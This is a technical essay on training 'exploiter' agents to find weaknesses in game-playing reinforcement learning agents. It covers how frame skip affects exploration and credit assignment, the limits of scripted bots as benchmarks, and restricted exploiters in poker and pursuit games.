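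An exploiter only has to beat one opponent, so poor transfer is not a defect. But the results suggest that testers should train a new exploiter for each target, or at least include some trained from scratch, because an exploiter adapted from an earlier success may miss an easy win.

### Built-in bots as a benchmark

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that researchers should be careful when evaluating agents against built-in bots, and that future work should include other opponents, such as trained agents. All the bots in their game had the same kind of weakness, so a 100% win rate was weak evidence of how well the agent could fight. Li and colleagues had already warned that results against hard-coded opponents are a limited measure of an agent's real ability.

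The problem is at least as old as reinforcement learning in commercial fighting games. In *Learning to Fight*, Graepel, Herbrich and Gold at Microsoft Research trained agents to play *Tao Feng*, a 2003 Xbox game. The built-in opponent had 64,000 lines of code, but some agents still found simple repetitive patterns that exploited gaps in its rules. One experiment penalised any loss of health on either side, to encourage peaceful behaviour, and the agent achieved a perfect score by combining sidesteps and blocks. The agents could also block, run or crouch for up to 50 frames at a time, about a second, because a very short block or step had almost no effect.

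Graepel and colleagues suggested using a learning agent during a game's development to test the built-in opponent systematically for exploitable weaknesses. The 2026 proposal applies this idea to trained opponents instead of scripted ones, and makes the agent's coarse control deliberate.

A stranger example comes from *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a game in which fighters try to knock each other off a platform. Firoiu and colleagues used two kinds of algorithm to train agents against the built-in bot at its hardest setting. Agents trained with one kind learned to attack and counter-attack much as people do. The others consistently learned to stand near the edge and let the bot begin a two-part attack. The bot's first blow hit the agent, but its second missed, and its momentum carried it off the stage to its death. Both kinds of agent beat the bot, but neither would have challenged even a low-level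 competitive player.

For years, researchers compared algorithms on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small *StarCraft II* battles in which a separate learning agent controls each friendly unit. Its makers described the enemy as the game's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lightweight imitation of the benchmark, tested that description after some of the battles raised doubts. In three scenarios, it changed the difficulty level and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The enemy behaved identically, and the rewards of agents acting at random matched to at least ten decimal places. The paper concluded that the built-in AI was almost certainly giving no orders. The enemy units followed one scripted command for the whole battle, to advance towards a point near the agents' starting position and attack.

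An agent can do well against an opponent this predictable while barely using its observations. Ellis, Cook and colleagues showed that SMAC did not require policies to respond to what they observed, by testing policies that received the elapsed time but no information about the battle. Similarly, an agent in Street Fighter could win by repeating a move regardless of distance and health.

Others have tried to fix the benchmark by changing the opponent. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, added a variety of opponent scripts and kept some out of training. Agents struggled against scripts they had not trained on, much as the Ryu-trained agent did against other characters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, replaced the scripts with learning algorithms, so that both sides learn. They give the same reason, that agents trained against a fixed bot tend to exploit its weaknesses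 and then do badly against opponents that fight differently.

The built-in bots are still strong by some measures. In FightLadder's ratings, they reached an Elo of 1541 on the right side of the screen, higher than any trained agent on that side, and only the league-trained agent outranked them on the left. All these agents had started from a policy trained against the hardest bot, so most of them had apparently lost the ability to beat it while learning to fight one another. A bot can therefore defeat most of a field of trained agents and still lose every game to an opponent that has found the right move to repeat. Built-in bots are useful as one opponent among several, because a low win rate against them shows that an agent has a weakness, but a high one shows only that it has learned to beat those bots.

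### The proposal and the missing experiment

In one sentence near the end of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training exploiters with frame skips that look far too high "could serve as a good, cheap test of robustness or exploitability of agents". In a sense they had already run this test on the bots, since an agent that trains only to beat one bot is effectively an exploiter.

No exploiter in the study trained against a frozen neural network, so the study did not compare slow and ordinary exploiters against a learned agent. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published that experiment since. Ding's July 2026 thesis still measures the exploitability of Street Fighter agents with ordinary PPO exploiters.

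An obvious objection is that scripted bots are unusually easy to exploit. A script can keep the same weakness forever, whereas an agent trained by self-play has faced opponents that learn to exploit its weaknesses. Self-play should remove the most basic ones, since an agent that lost to repeated low kicks would soon face a version of itself that used them. If so, a trained agent is least likely to lose to the strategies that slow exploiters find most easily.

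The bot's weakness explains why an agent could win 100% of games, but not why the agent at frame skip 4 won only 74%. That agent faced the same bot and could have played the slower agent's strategy, but failed to find it. This is evidence that coarse control helped the search, subject to the reservation about game time above. But the help depended on a crude winning strategy existing, and the study can't show how often one exists against trained agents.

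Evidence from elsewhere suggests that it is true of some. Both PPO exploiters and people beat FightLadder's trained fighters, although the low kicks that people used had to be well timed, which may be difficult for an agent that decides once a second. A closer case is the Smash Bros. agent built by Firoiu and colleagues, which after two weeks of self-play came out ahead of all ten ranked players it faced, with 65 knockouts to 36. One player then discovered that crouching at the edge of the stage kept the agent from attacking and eventually led it to fall off the other side. An exploiter with a very high frame skip could carry out a strategy this simple. The researchers suspected that the agent had never met anything like it, because it had only played copies of itself.

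The same work also supports the objection. The researchers trained six networks, each playing a different character, against one another. These networks did not show the odd behaviour, and when later agents trained against them, none found a similarly degenerate way to win. More varied training may have removed the weakness. But the later agents were not designed as slow exploiters, and the project's usual setting was 30 decisions a second, so their failure doesn't show that slower ones would have failed too.

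Nguyen and colleagues expect the advantage of slow control to have limits, because stronger opponents may sometimes force an agent to decide more often to respond in time. A trained fighter that reliably punishes a repeated attack would be such an opponent. An exploiter at frame skip 60 might lose every game against it, while one at frame skip 8 might still win.

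## Why holding actions longer makes weaknesses easier to find

An exploiter that holds its actions for longer has fewer strategies to choose from, and a faster exploiter could use all of them too. If the slower exploiter still finds more weaknesses, it must be because winning strategies are easier to learn at that pace. Holding actions longer can change several factors that make learning easier, and the Street Fighter experiment changed them all at once.

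### Fewer options, more wins

As the opening section noted, a faster player can copy a slower one by repeating each action. Write Π₈ and Π₁₆ for the sets of policies open to players with frame skips of 8 and 16. Π₈ contains everything in Π₁₆, so against any frozen target π

max over σ in Π₁₆ of *u*(σ, π) ≤ max over σ in Π₈ of *u*(σ, π)

The same is true of any two frame skips where one is a multiple of the other. So every strategy available to the slower Street Fighter agents was also available to the agent at a frame skip of 4, but the slower agents won more often.

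An agent needs some memory to copy a slower player exactly. Nguyen and colleagues gave the network 12 past images, taken 8 frames apart, but no record of its own actions. To imitate an arbitrary policy with a frame skip of 16, an agent with a frame skip of 8 has to track whether it is halfway through a hold, which the images show only indirectly. An agent that always repeats the same action doesn't need this information, and most of the winning strategies were close to doing that. The argument also assumes that FightLadder's ready-made special moves work the same way at every frame skip. With these caveats, and apart from luck in training, the higher win rates must come from easier learning.

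### What changes with the frame skip

The table shows how much changes when a tester alters only the frame skip. It assumes 60 frames per second, a one-minute round, and the discount factor of 0.94 that Nguyen and colleagues used.

| Frame skip | Chance of holding one given action for 48 frames | Decisions per round | Planning horizon | Game frames in 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48⁻¹², or 1 in 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 900 | 1.1 s | 40 million |
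| 8 | 48⁻⁶, or 1 in 12 billion | 450 | 2.2 s | 80 million |
| 16 | 48⁻³, or 1 in 110,592 | 225 | 4.4 s | 160 million |
| 48 | 1 in 48 | 75 | 13.3 s | 480 million |
| 60 | 1 in 48 | 60 | 16.7 s | 600 million |

The chances in the second column concern *exploration*, because an agent has to stumble on a good strategy before it can learn from it. FightLadder offers 48 combinations of movement and attack, plus special moves. Suppose a target has a weakness that appears only when its opponent holds one particular combination for 48 frames, or 0.8 seconds. At a frame skip of 4, a player who acts at random has to pick that combination 12 times in a row. In 10 million random decisions, the player will almost certainly never hold it long enough at a frame skip of 4 or 8, but will do so about 90 times at 16 and more than 200,000 times at 48.

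These odds exaggerate the advantage of slow control, because PPO stops acting at random once it starts earning rewards. When the policy gives the right action a probability of one half, the chance of choosing it 12 times in a row is 1 in 4,096, and the chance of choosing it three times in a row is 1 in 8. This reduces the advantage from a factor of 10¹⁵ to about 500. The odds matter most when a partly completed sequence earns no reward. If each punch in a series does some damage, the faster agent can learn the series one punch at a time.

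*Footsies*, the simplified fighting game from the opening section, has an attack like that. A player charges it by holding the attack button for 60 frames, then releases the button while moving forwards or backwards. At a frame skip of 4, charging takes 15 consecutive attack choices. Half of the six available actions include the attack button, and a third move forwards or backwards without it, so a random player succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3, or about 0.001%. At a frame skip of 60, the same player would succeed one time in six. McDonald and colleagues found that their agents almost never used the move, although one type of agent used it briefly and then stopped. When they added actions that start and end the charge with one choice each, agents used it far more. But the added actions brought no clear improvement in win rate against a random opponent, so making a move easier to find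 does not guarantee that agents will win more often.

Nguyen and colleagues gave their agents a small reward for randomness, which FightLadder's published settings lack. The fine-tuned agents still settled on a single move, so the lack of such a reward can't explain that behavior.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which decisions earned a reward. Suppose a fireball hits one second after the agent throws it. In that second, the agent makes about 15 further decisions at a frame skip of 4, but at most one at a frame skip of 60. With FightLadder's settings, PPO combines the rewards that follow a decision with the network's own predictions, and a reward *n* decisions later enters directly with weight (0.94 × 0.95)ⁿ. At a frame skip of 4, the decision to throw the fireball gets about 18% of the weight given to the decision made when it hits. The irrelevant decisions average out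 over enough rounds because they come before both hits and misses, but this takes more rounds for an agent that makes 900 decisions per round than for one that makes 60.

A third difference is how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount of 0.94, a reward one decision later counts for 94% as much, a reward two decisions later for 0.94², or about 88%, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.94), or about 17, a common measure of how many decisions ahead the agent effectively plans. That many decisions cover 1.1 seconds at a frame skip of 4 and 16.7 seconds at 60. The fast agent therefore got little credit for actions that brought rewards more than a few seconds later, such as wearing an opponent down.

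This discount may also help explain why agents that set their own timing preferred long holds. At a frame skip of 4, a bonus for winning that is five seconds away lies 75 decisions ahead and counts for about 1% of its value. At a frame skip of 16, it lies about 19 decisions ahead and counts for 31%. An agent that expects to win can therefore increase its discounted reward by holding actions longer, even if it fights no better. Discounting by elapsed frames would remove this incentive, but standard PPO discounts by decisions.

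Nguyen and colleagues attribute their results to easier exploration and credit assignment. Their experiment could not separate these two effects from each other or from the effect of the longer horizon, because changing the frame skip changed everything in the table. A useful control would be an agent with a frame skip of 4 and a discount of 0.996, which looks about as far ahead in seconds as the slowest agent did. If it also won every game, the horizon would be the main cause, and a tester could get most of the benefit without giving up fast reactions.

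The win rates of the self-timing agents are consistent with any of these causes. An agent with separate heads and holds of 4 to 16 frames won 83% of its games. A similar agent that could also choose 32 frames won all of its games. An agent that drew its holds at random from the 4-to-16 range won 80%, so choosing the timing added little compared with having a longer hold available.

### Frame skip in other games

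Researchers first used frame skip mainly to save computation. Evidence that it could also improve learning goes back to the 1990s, and some later work helps distinguish the causes of the improvement.

Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, trained agents on six Atari games that ran at 60 frames a second. They compared agents that decided on every frame with agents that skipped 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. The best agents in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, skipped 180 frames, or three seconds. The best agents in *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider* skipped 60. *Pong* and *Breakout* needed low frame skips because the player has to move a paddle precisely to meet a ball. Every agent that skipped 180 frames in *Breakout* scored zero.

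These agents learned by evolution, in which an algorithm scores whole networks on complete games and breeds the better ones. This method has no discount and doesn't assign credit to individual decisions, so the gains from long holds must have come from something else. Braylan and colleagues suggest that one source was broader exploration, since long holds made the agents' behaviour more varied. However, they recorded the highest score any agent reached in a game, which may favour strategies that succeed only occasionally.

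A later method, from *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020), lengthened only the exploratory actions. Many agents use *ε-greedy* exploration, in which they normally take the action they rate highest but choose at random with a small probability ε. Any particular sequence of *k* exploratory actions then has probability (ε/|A|)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of actions. This shrinks exponentially with *k*, like the chances in the table. The new method repeats each random action for a random number of steps, usually few but occasionally very many. On 57 Atari games, this raised the median score of a strong agent called R2D2 from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human benchmark, and cut a measure of its remaining shortfall against people from 0.102 to 0.077. Most of the benefit came in games where rewards are hard to find.

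R2D2 held actions only during these exploratory stretches and otherwise made decisions at its usual rate. The gains therefore show that holding actions can by itself help exploration, although they are much smaller than the calculation for a random player implies. They also suggest another kind of exploiter, one that holds actions for longer while exploring but can still react quickly once it has learned how.

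Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what repetition costs as well as what it gains. Their *price of inertia* is the most an agent can lose by repeating an action once:

Δ = max over *s*, *a* of [ *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *aa*) ]

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted reward from taking action *a* once in state *s* and playing perfectly afterwards, and *Q*\*(*s*, *aa*) is the reward from taking it twice before playing perfectly. With a discount of γ per time step, an agent that must hold each action for *d* steps loses at most

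Δ · (1 − γ^(d−1)) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ^d) ]

compared with the best possible play. Against this loss stands a gain in learning. An agent that misjudges the value of its actions by a small amount repeats the mistake at every decision. The bound on the resulting loss is proportional to γ^d/(1 − γ^d). If γ is 0.99, this factor is 99 for an agent that decides at every step, 24 for one that decides every 4 steps and 1.2 for one that decides every 60. Intermediate values of *d* are likely to work best, especially when the price of inertia is low and the learner is inaccurate.

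In this analysis, the agent looks equally far ahead in time at every frame skip, so it makes fewer decisions over that period when the frame skip is longer. The Street Fighter agents instead looked 17 decisions ahead at every frame skip, so those with longer frame skips looked further ahead in time. The analysis therefore covers only part of what happened with those agents. It also concerns learners that estimate the value of each action, and PPO works differently.

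The price of inertia, the performance an agent loses by holding its actions longer, is still a useful idea for exploiters. A frozen target is part of the exploiter's environment, so this loss depends on the target as well as on the game. It may be close to zero against a scripted bot that keeps walking into the same fireball, and high against a trained fighter that punishes any attack the exploiter holds too long.

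Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also compared frame skip with the discount in *Acrobot*, where an agent swings a two-link arm to raise its tip to a certain height as quickly as possible. Without discounting or holding actions, the learned policies took about 107 steps. A discount of 0.99 reduced this to about 96. Holding each action for five steps, with no discount, reduced it further, so frame skip did more than shorten the horizon. The best results came from combining a small discount with holds of three steps.

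The soccer experiment is closer to the use of exploiters, because one defender learned against fixed, built-in attackers. An episode took about 100 decisions on average, with a single reward at the end. The learner did only slightly better than random play when it decided at every step, but when it held each action for 32 steps, it outperformed a defender from HELIOS, a team that had won the RoboCup robot soccer competition in 2010 and 2012. However, the learner's actions were instructions such as "go to ball" and "mark player", which keep adjusting to the play during a hold, unlike a held punch. Longer holds also did not make exploration by itself dramatically easier, since random play stopped 10% of attacks when it switched actions at every step and 15% when it held them for 128 steps.

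More recent work confirms that the setting matters, but not that holding actions longer is generally better. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that frame skip still had a large effect on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, in five Atari games. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compared controllers that decided every 32 milliseconds with controllers that decided every 128 milliseconds, which is close to FightLadder's default rate. The paper's own method kept most of its performance at the slower rate, but the other controllers lost more. Frequent decisions made credit assignment harder, according to the paper, but they also limited the damage from any one poor decision.

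### What "cheap" means

The slow Street Fighter agents probably took the most game time to train. Li and colleagues built FightLadder on Stable Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms. Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* defines the training budget as the number of interactions with the environment, and in FightLadder one interaction lasts for the whole frame skip. The 10 million steps were therefore almost certainly 10 million decisions, which supports the fifteenfold difference in game time between the slowest and fastest agents.

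Li and colleagues report that FightLadder runs at about 1,936 frames a second. If that speed counts individual game frames, one copy of the game would need roughly six hours to run the 40 million frames at a frame skip of 4, and 86 hours to run the 600 million at a frame skip of 60. Running several copies in parallel shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio between them.

The slow agents also played many more rounds. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight copies of the game and updated the policy after 512 decisions in each. At a frame skip of 4, 512 decisions take 34 seconds of play, which might not include the end of a round. At 60, they take more than eight minutes. If rounds last a minute, 10 million decisions cover about 11,000 rounds at a frame skip of 4 and 167,000 at 60. The extra experience may account for some of the slow agents' success.

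Other researchers take care to avoid this confusion. Castro describes the standard Atari budget as 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions at a frame skip of 4. PyTorch's *correct_for_frame_skip* documents a function that divides frame budgets by the frame skip, so that a user who wants a million frames doesn't accidentally collect several million. For a competition with a limit of 8 million steps, AIcrowd's *Timesteps budget when using frameskip* told competitors who skipped every other frame to set their training to 4 million.

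Slow exploiters become cheap when the comparison holds game time constant. In 40 million frames, an exploiter at a frame skip of 60 makes about 667,000 decisions, a fifteenth as many as one at 4. How much money or time this saves depends on what a decision costs. If running one frame costs *c* and one decision costs *q*, including the learning that follows from it, then training for *F* frames at a frame skip of *k* costs

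*F* · (*c* + *q*/*k*)

Raising the frame skip from 4 to 60 cuts training compute by a factor of about 4.5 when a decision takes as much compute as running 20 frames of the game. The same change saves less than a fifth if a decision takes only as much as one frame. The reduction approaches a factor of 15 only when running the game takes almost no compute.

This assumes that the slow exploiter needs no more game time than the fast one, which nobody has tested in Street Fighter. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well the agent with a frame skip of 60 was doing after 667,000 decisions. If it was already winning every game, the test would need as little computation as they suggest, but it might equally have needed most of its 600 million frames to get that good. At least the slow exploiter needs almost no extra programming, because frame skip is usually a single number in the settings.

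### What a slow exploiter misses

An exploiter that decides once a second can hold a block in advance, but it usually can't block an attack it has just seen. McDonald and colleagues list the duration of each *Footsies* attack in frames, which allows a rough calculation of how often the exploiter could react in time. A player can block in response only in the frames before the attack can hit, and can punish a miss only while the attacker recovers. If decisions come every *k* frames and the attack begins at a random point between them, the chance that a decision falls within a window of *w* frames is *w*/*k*, or 100% if *w* is greater than *k*.

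| Response | Window | Frame skip 4 | Frame skip 8 | Frame skip 16 | Frame skip 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a basic attack | 4 frames | 100% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Block a special attack | 11 frames | 100% | 100% | 69% | 18% |
| Punish a missed basic attack | 16 frames | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Punish a missed special attack | 29 frames | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The true chances are lower, since a counterattack takes time to land and many games delay each action's effect. The exploiter can therefore rarely use a weakness that requires reacting to the target, and it may never discover it.

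FightLadder's trained fighters probably have at least one weakness of this kind, to well-timed low kicks. According to the project page by Li and colleagues, the people who used those kicks played at the same control frequency as the agents, so they could act less often than ordinary players, but probably still several times a second.

A fixed frame skip also restricts when an exploiter can start an action. If it decides every 60 frames, starting at frame 0, it can't begin an attack at frame 90. Dabney and colleagues describe the same problem in a simple chain of states, where an explorer that always moves in multiples of *k* steps can only make choices at every *k*th state. Varying the length of the holds fixes this. It may also lead to less brittle strategies, because the Street Fighter agent with random holds of 4 to 16 frames won a third of its games against characters it had never met,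 while the agents with fixed frame skips won between 7% and 14%. This would help a tester who wanted to try the same exploiter on several targets, though it hardly matters for a single target.

Long holds can also be wasteful. Dabney and colleagues expect them to do badly in mazes that change direction every few steps, in places where obstacles end the episode at once, and wherever an explorer can spend thousands of steps walking into a wall. Similarly, holding an attack in a fighting game can leave the exploiter open. If the target punishes this every time, the exploiter loses most of its early rounds and learns mainly which actions are bad.

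A frozen target doesn't learn from one match to the next, so being predictable hurts an exploiter less than one might expect. Repeating an attack is risky only if the target has already learned to counter it or has enough memory to adapt during a match. But self-play may have taught the target such counters, and at FightLadder's default frame skip of 8, the target makes seven or eight decisions during each one-second hold, which gives it several chances to respond to the attack.

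McDonald and colleagues tested their *Footsies* agents against the slowest possible opponent, one that never does anything. Agents trained with no delay between decision and action failed badly against it because they had learned to wait for the opponent to attack. Agents trained with a 12-frame delay, which made many attacks too fast to react to, beat it nearly every time. Doing nothing can't win a round of *Footsies*, so the failure appears as draws, which a tester who counts only the opponent's wins would miss. The weakness is real and very easy to find, but it doesn't raise exploitability above zero in a game where a draw has the same value as perfect play by both sides.

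Turn-based games have no direct counterpart to frame skip. Holding an action works in Street Fighter because one frame is nearly the same as the next, so a good action usually remains good for a while. In Go, each move changes the board. A player can't repeat a move on an occupied point, and committing to several moves in advance would mean ignoring the opponent's replies. Poker players can raise several times in a row, but each raise is a separate choice, and new cards may have appeared in between. An exploiter for such games could still have restricted controls, but the restriction would have to be on something other than time.

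## Other unusual settings an exploiter can be given

Frame skip is one of many settings a tester can change, and what a win proves depends on which settings are changed. Some settings restrict the exploiter during play by giving it fewer decisions, fewer actions, less information or slower reactions. Its wins are still legal play, because an ordinary player could choose to play under the same limits. Other settings, such as the discount, the reward, the starting policy and the training budget, change only how the exploiter learns. Its wins then count in full, however odd the training was, because the finished exploiter plays by the normal rules. A high frame skip restricts play and also affects learning, by changing exploration and the planning horizon.

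A tester can also give the exploiter powers that no real opponent has, such as a view of the target's hidden cards. A win with such powers may not indicate a weakness in the target. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that plays each option with probability one third has an exploitability of zero, but an exploiter that sees each choice before making its own will beat it every round.

A restricted exploiter's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability for the same reason that a slow exploiter's do. Winnings that depend on extra powers don't. If Π is the set of policies open to a normal player, and Π₊ also includes policies with extra powers, then

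max over σ in Π of *u*(σ, π) ≤ max over σ in Π₊ of *u*(σ, π)

Extra powers can therefore help only to show that the target is robust. If a perfect opponent who saw the target's cards would gain little, an ordinary opponent would gain no more. But a trained exploiter may not play perfectly, so its failure when it sees the cards doesn't prove that a perfect opponent would gain little.

Fast reactions are a borderline case. *Street Fighter II* accepts input on every frame, so an exploiter that decides 60 times a second breaks no rule of the game as programmed, though it would be cheating in a competition that imposes a reaction delay. If the target decides only 7.5 times a second, some of the exploiter's wins may come from the target's slower controls, and retraining the target at that slower rate might not help.

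### Poker with only a few bets

Restricting an exploiter's actions has worked remarkably well in poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested strong programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet any number of chips. Their exploiter, Local Best Response, calculates its moves during play instead of training beforehand. It begins by treating all the hands the target could hold as equally likely. After the target takes an action *a* in situation *s*, the exploiter asks the target's program how probable that action would have been with each hand *h*, and updates its estimate *p*(*h*):

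*p*(*h*) ← *p*(*h*) · π(*a* | *s*, *h*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

To choose its own action, it assumes that the target will either fold at once or join it in checking and calling until the end. Suppose the pot holds *P* chips, the exploiter needs *c* more to match the target's bet, and it is considering a raise of *b*. If the target folds with probability *f*, and the exploiter otherwise wins with probability *w*, the raise is worth

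*U*(*b*) = *f* · *P* + (1 − *f*) · [ *w* · (*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*) · (*c* + *b*) ]

Folding is worth zero, and the exploiter takes the option with the highest value. It never sees the target's actual cards, so it plays legal poker. However, it needs the target's exact probabilities for every possible hand, which an online opponent would not have.

The table shows the exploiter's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the main annual competition for poker programs in 2016.

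| Exploiter's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in; last two rounds only | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Fold, call or 56 bet sizes; all four rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call or 56 bet sizes; last two rounds only | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

An exploiter that could never bet still beat all three competition programs. With 56 bet sizes, it won about eight times as much from Hyperborean when it had to check or call through the first two of the four rounds as when it could bet throughout. When it could bet throughout, it made large bets too early, before it had learned much about the target's hand, or scared the target into folding a small pot. As with frame skip, the exploiter with more options could have played the same way as the restricted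 one but chose worse actions. Against Slumbot, it did slightly better with two bet sizes than with 56. Restricted exploiters also ran faster, taking about half an hour to play 1,000 hands with only folding and calling, compared with up to eight hours with every bet size.

Restricting the bets also helped to locate the weakness. Programs like these solve a simplified version of poker that groups similar hands together and includes only a few bet sizes. During play, they translate any other bet into one of those sizes. The exploiter won heavily using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the simplified games almost always include, so most of the losses must have come from grouping the hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) instead attributes the losses to the translation.

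Full Cards, a program that doesn't group hands but was built with only those two bet sizes, had the opposite weakness. The exploiter lost to it when limited to the same bets, although an exact best response with those bets would have won 90. With other bet sizes, the exploiter won 2,403. A tester who had tried only restricted versions of the exploiter would have missed this weakness.

### Exploiters that see less or react late

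An exploiter may not need to see its target at all. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained exploiters in simulated chases, where the target controlled a team of predators and the exploiter controlled faster prey. They hid predators from the prey at random, beyond a certain distance, or inside a forest. They trained a separate policy for each number of predators in view, and shared experience among these policies because some situations were rare.

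The exploiters cut the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its baseline, depending on what the researchers hid. That baseline is easy to beat because it was measured against prey that moved at a fixed speed and changed direction only after a collision. Comparisons with trained prey are more informative. In one scenario, two prey faced three predators, and the prey missed a quarter of sightings at random. The predators caught prey trained by self-play in 92% of episodes, prey trained by an ordinary exploiter method in 78%, and SUB-PLAY's prey in 58%.

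In the same scenario, the predators caught completely blind prey in 64% of episodes and fully sighted prey in 63%, although they collided with the blind prey more often. With a different learning algorithm, hiding a quarter of the prey's sightings lowered the catch rate from 49% to 40%. Ma and colleagues think the prey learned more easily from simpler input. The prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed, which takes little information.

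Running away seems to have worked because of how these particular targets behaved, not because it is good play against any predator, since scripted predators caught SUB-PLAY's prey slightly more often than they caught the baseline prey. Training took on average 2.39% as long as training the targets.

An exploiter could also be given a reaction delay. If it sees each frame 12 frames late, it reacts slowly but can still start an attack on any frame, unlike an exploiter with a frame skip of 60. Training both kinds against the same target would help show whether the benefit of a high frame skip comes from making fewer decisions.

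### A budget for decisions

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future agents could have a maximum number of decisions per game or per second and would have to learn when to use them. With 60 decisions in a one-minute round, an exploiter could hold a block for several seconds and then make five quick decisions when the target left an opening. Any strategy possible at a frame skip of 60 would also fit within this budget, so in principle this exploiter could do at least as well. But learning would be harder, since it would need to choose when to make each decision and track how many remained.

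Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, used a price instead of a cap. They trained agents on Atari games with the reward

*r* = *r*_task − *c*

at each step where the agent made a decision, and with no charge while it held an action. The agent chose an action and held it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. For each game, the researchers set *c* to the average reward per decision that an ordinary agent had earned. The agents that paid for decisions made 3.6 a second on average, compared with 12 for the ordinary agents, and scored higher on 75% of 46 games.

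Both kinds of agent trained for 40 million decisions, so the slower agents had more playing time in each game, as in the Street Fighter experiment. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains the higher scores, because the games where agents saved the most decisions were not necessarily those where scores rose the most.

Unlike the Street Fighter agents that controlled their own timing, these agents adjusted theirs to the situation. In *Pong*, the agent decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often after hitting it. The penalty may not be the only reason for the difference, since an agent could beat the Street Fighter bots without careful timing.

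A penalty per decision could also spoil a test if it were too high. In *Breakout*, the agent halved its rate of decisions early in training, before it had learned to play well, because deciding less was the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Suppose an exploiter earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and loses 0.05 per decision. A win that takes 60 decisions is worth −2, while a loss after only 10 is worth −1.5. The exploiter would learn to lose quickly, so its low win rate would not be evidence about the target's robustness. A cap avoids this problem because it leaves the reward for winning unchanged.

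### Learning from the target's own estimates

Other settings make learning easier for the exploiter without changing its controls. For example, a tester can start the exploiter from a policy that imitates people or train it first against early checkpoints of the target. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) changed the reward. The researchers, from the game company Ubisoft and McGill University, wanted league training fast enough for studios that change their games daily.

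Many targets already contain a network that estimates their own prospects. Because the game is zero-sum, the exploiter can reverse the sign of the target's estimate and use it as feedback after every move, without waiting for the result. If the exploiter takes action *a* in state *s* and the target next faces state *s′*, the exploiter's reward is

*R*_minimax(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − α · γ · (1 − *d*) · max over *b* of *Q*_target(*s′*, *b*)

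*R* is the ordinary reward for winning or losing, and *Q*_target(*s′*, *b*) is the target's estimate of how well it will do after action *b*. The discount is γ, *d* is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise, and α sets the weight of the extra term. With α at 0.01 and γ at 0.995, a position that the target rates at +0.5 lowers the exploiter's reward by about 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for winning. The researchers also shift the extra term so that it is never positive. Otherwise, an exploiter might prolong the game in a position that the target rates as bad, collecting a small reward at every step instead of winning.

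The exploiter uses these estimates only during training, so its wins are as legitimate as any other exploiter's. However, the reward may steer it away from some weaknesses. If the target is confident in a position it is about to lose, the formula penalises the exploiter for reaching that position, even though the target's mistaken confidence may be what makes it exploitable. With a small α, the reward for winning can outweigh the penalty, but only once the exploiter has found the win.

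Bairamian and colleagues first used ordinary game programs as opponents, and used the programs' evaluations instead of a trained network's. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent calculated every line of play to the end, so its evaluations were exact and it couldn't lose. In Connect 4, it looked only three moves ahead and otherwise played more or less at random. In both games, the Minimax Exploiter learned much faster than an agent that used the same algorithm, deep Q-learning, but was trained only on wins and losses.

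One variant set the discount in the learning update to zero and α to 1, so it ignored everything after the next position and chose whichever move left the opponent with the lowest evaluation. Its performance depended heavily on the accuracy of those evaluations. In tic-tac-toe, it did about as well as the full method because the evaluation was exact and already accounted for everything that mattered about the future. In Connect 4, where the evaluation missed anything more than three moves away, its average score dropped to about −0.75, equivalent to winning one game in eight if there were no draws. The full method learned from the same flawed evaluations but didn't rely on them completely, since it also learned from the results of whole games.

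In Atari *Boxing*, the Minimax Exploiter learned faster than an agent rewarded only for winning, but more slowly than one rewarded for every punch it landed. Being hit does little harm in that game, so rewarding aggression works well. A tester who knows of such a simple reward may not need the target's estimates.

The largest experiment used duels between two knights in *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game. The agents chose among 36 actions up to ten times a second. Each main agent trained in a small league, and the exploiter had to win 85% of its duels against a frozen copy of the main agent before training moved on. In 100 hours, the league with the Minimax Exploiter produced 16 exploiters that reached this threshold, and the league with an ordinary exploiter produced 13. The 23% gain is modest, and the comparison is imperfect because each league trained its own main agent, so the exploiters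 faced different targets.

The main agent from the Minimax league won between 66% and 80% of 1,000 duels against each of the main agents from three other leagues. Bairamian and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but they base this on matches between the best agents from each league, not on new exploiters trained against each of them.

### A few samples in Diplomacy

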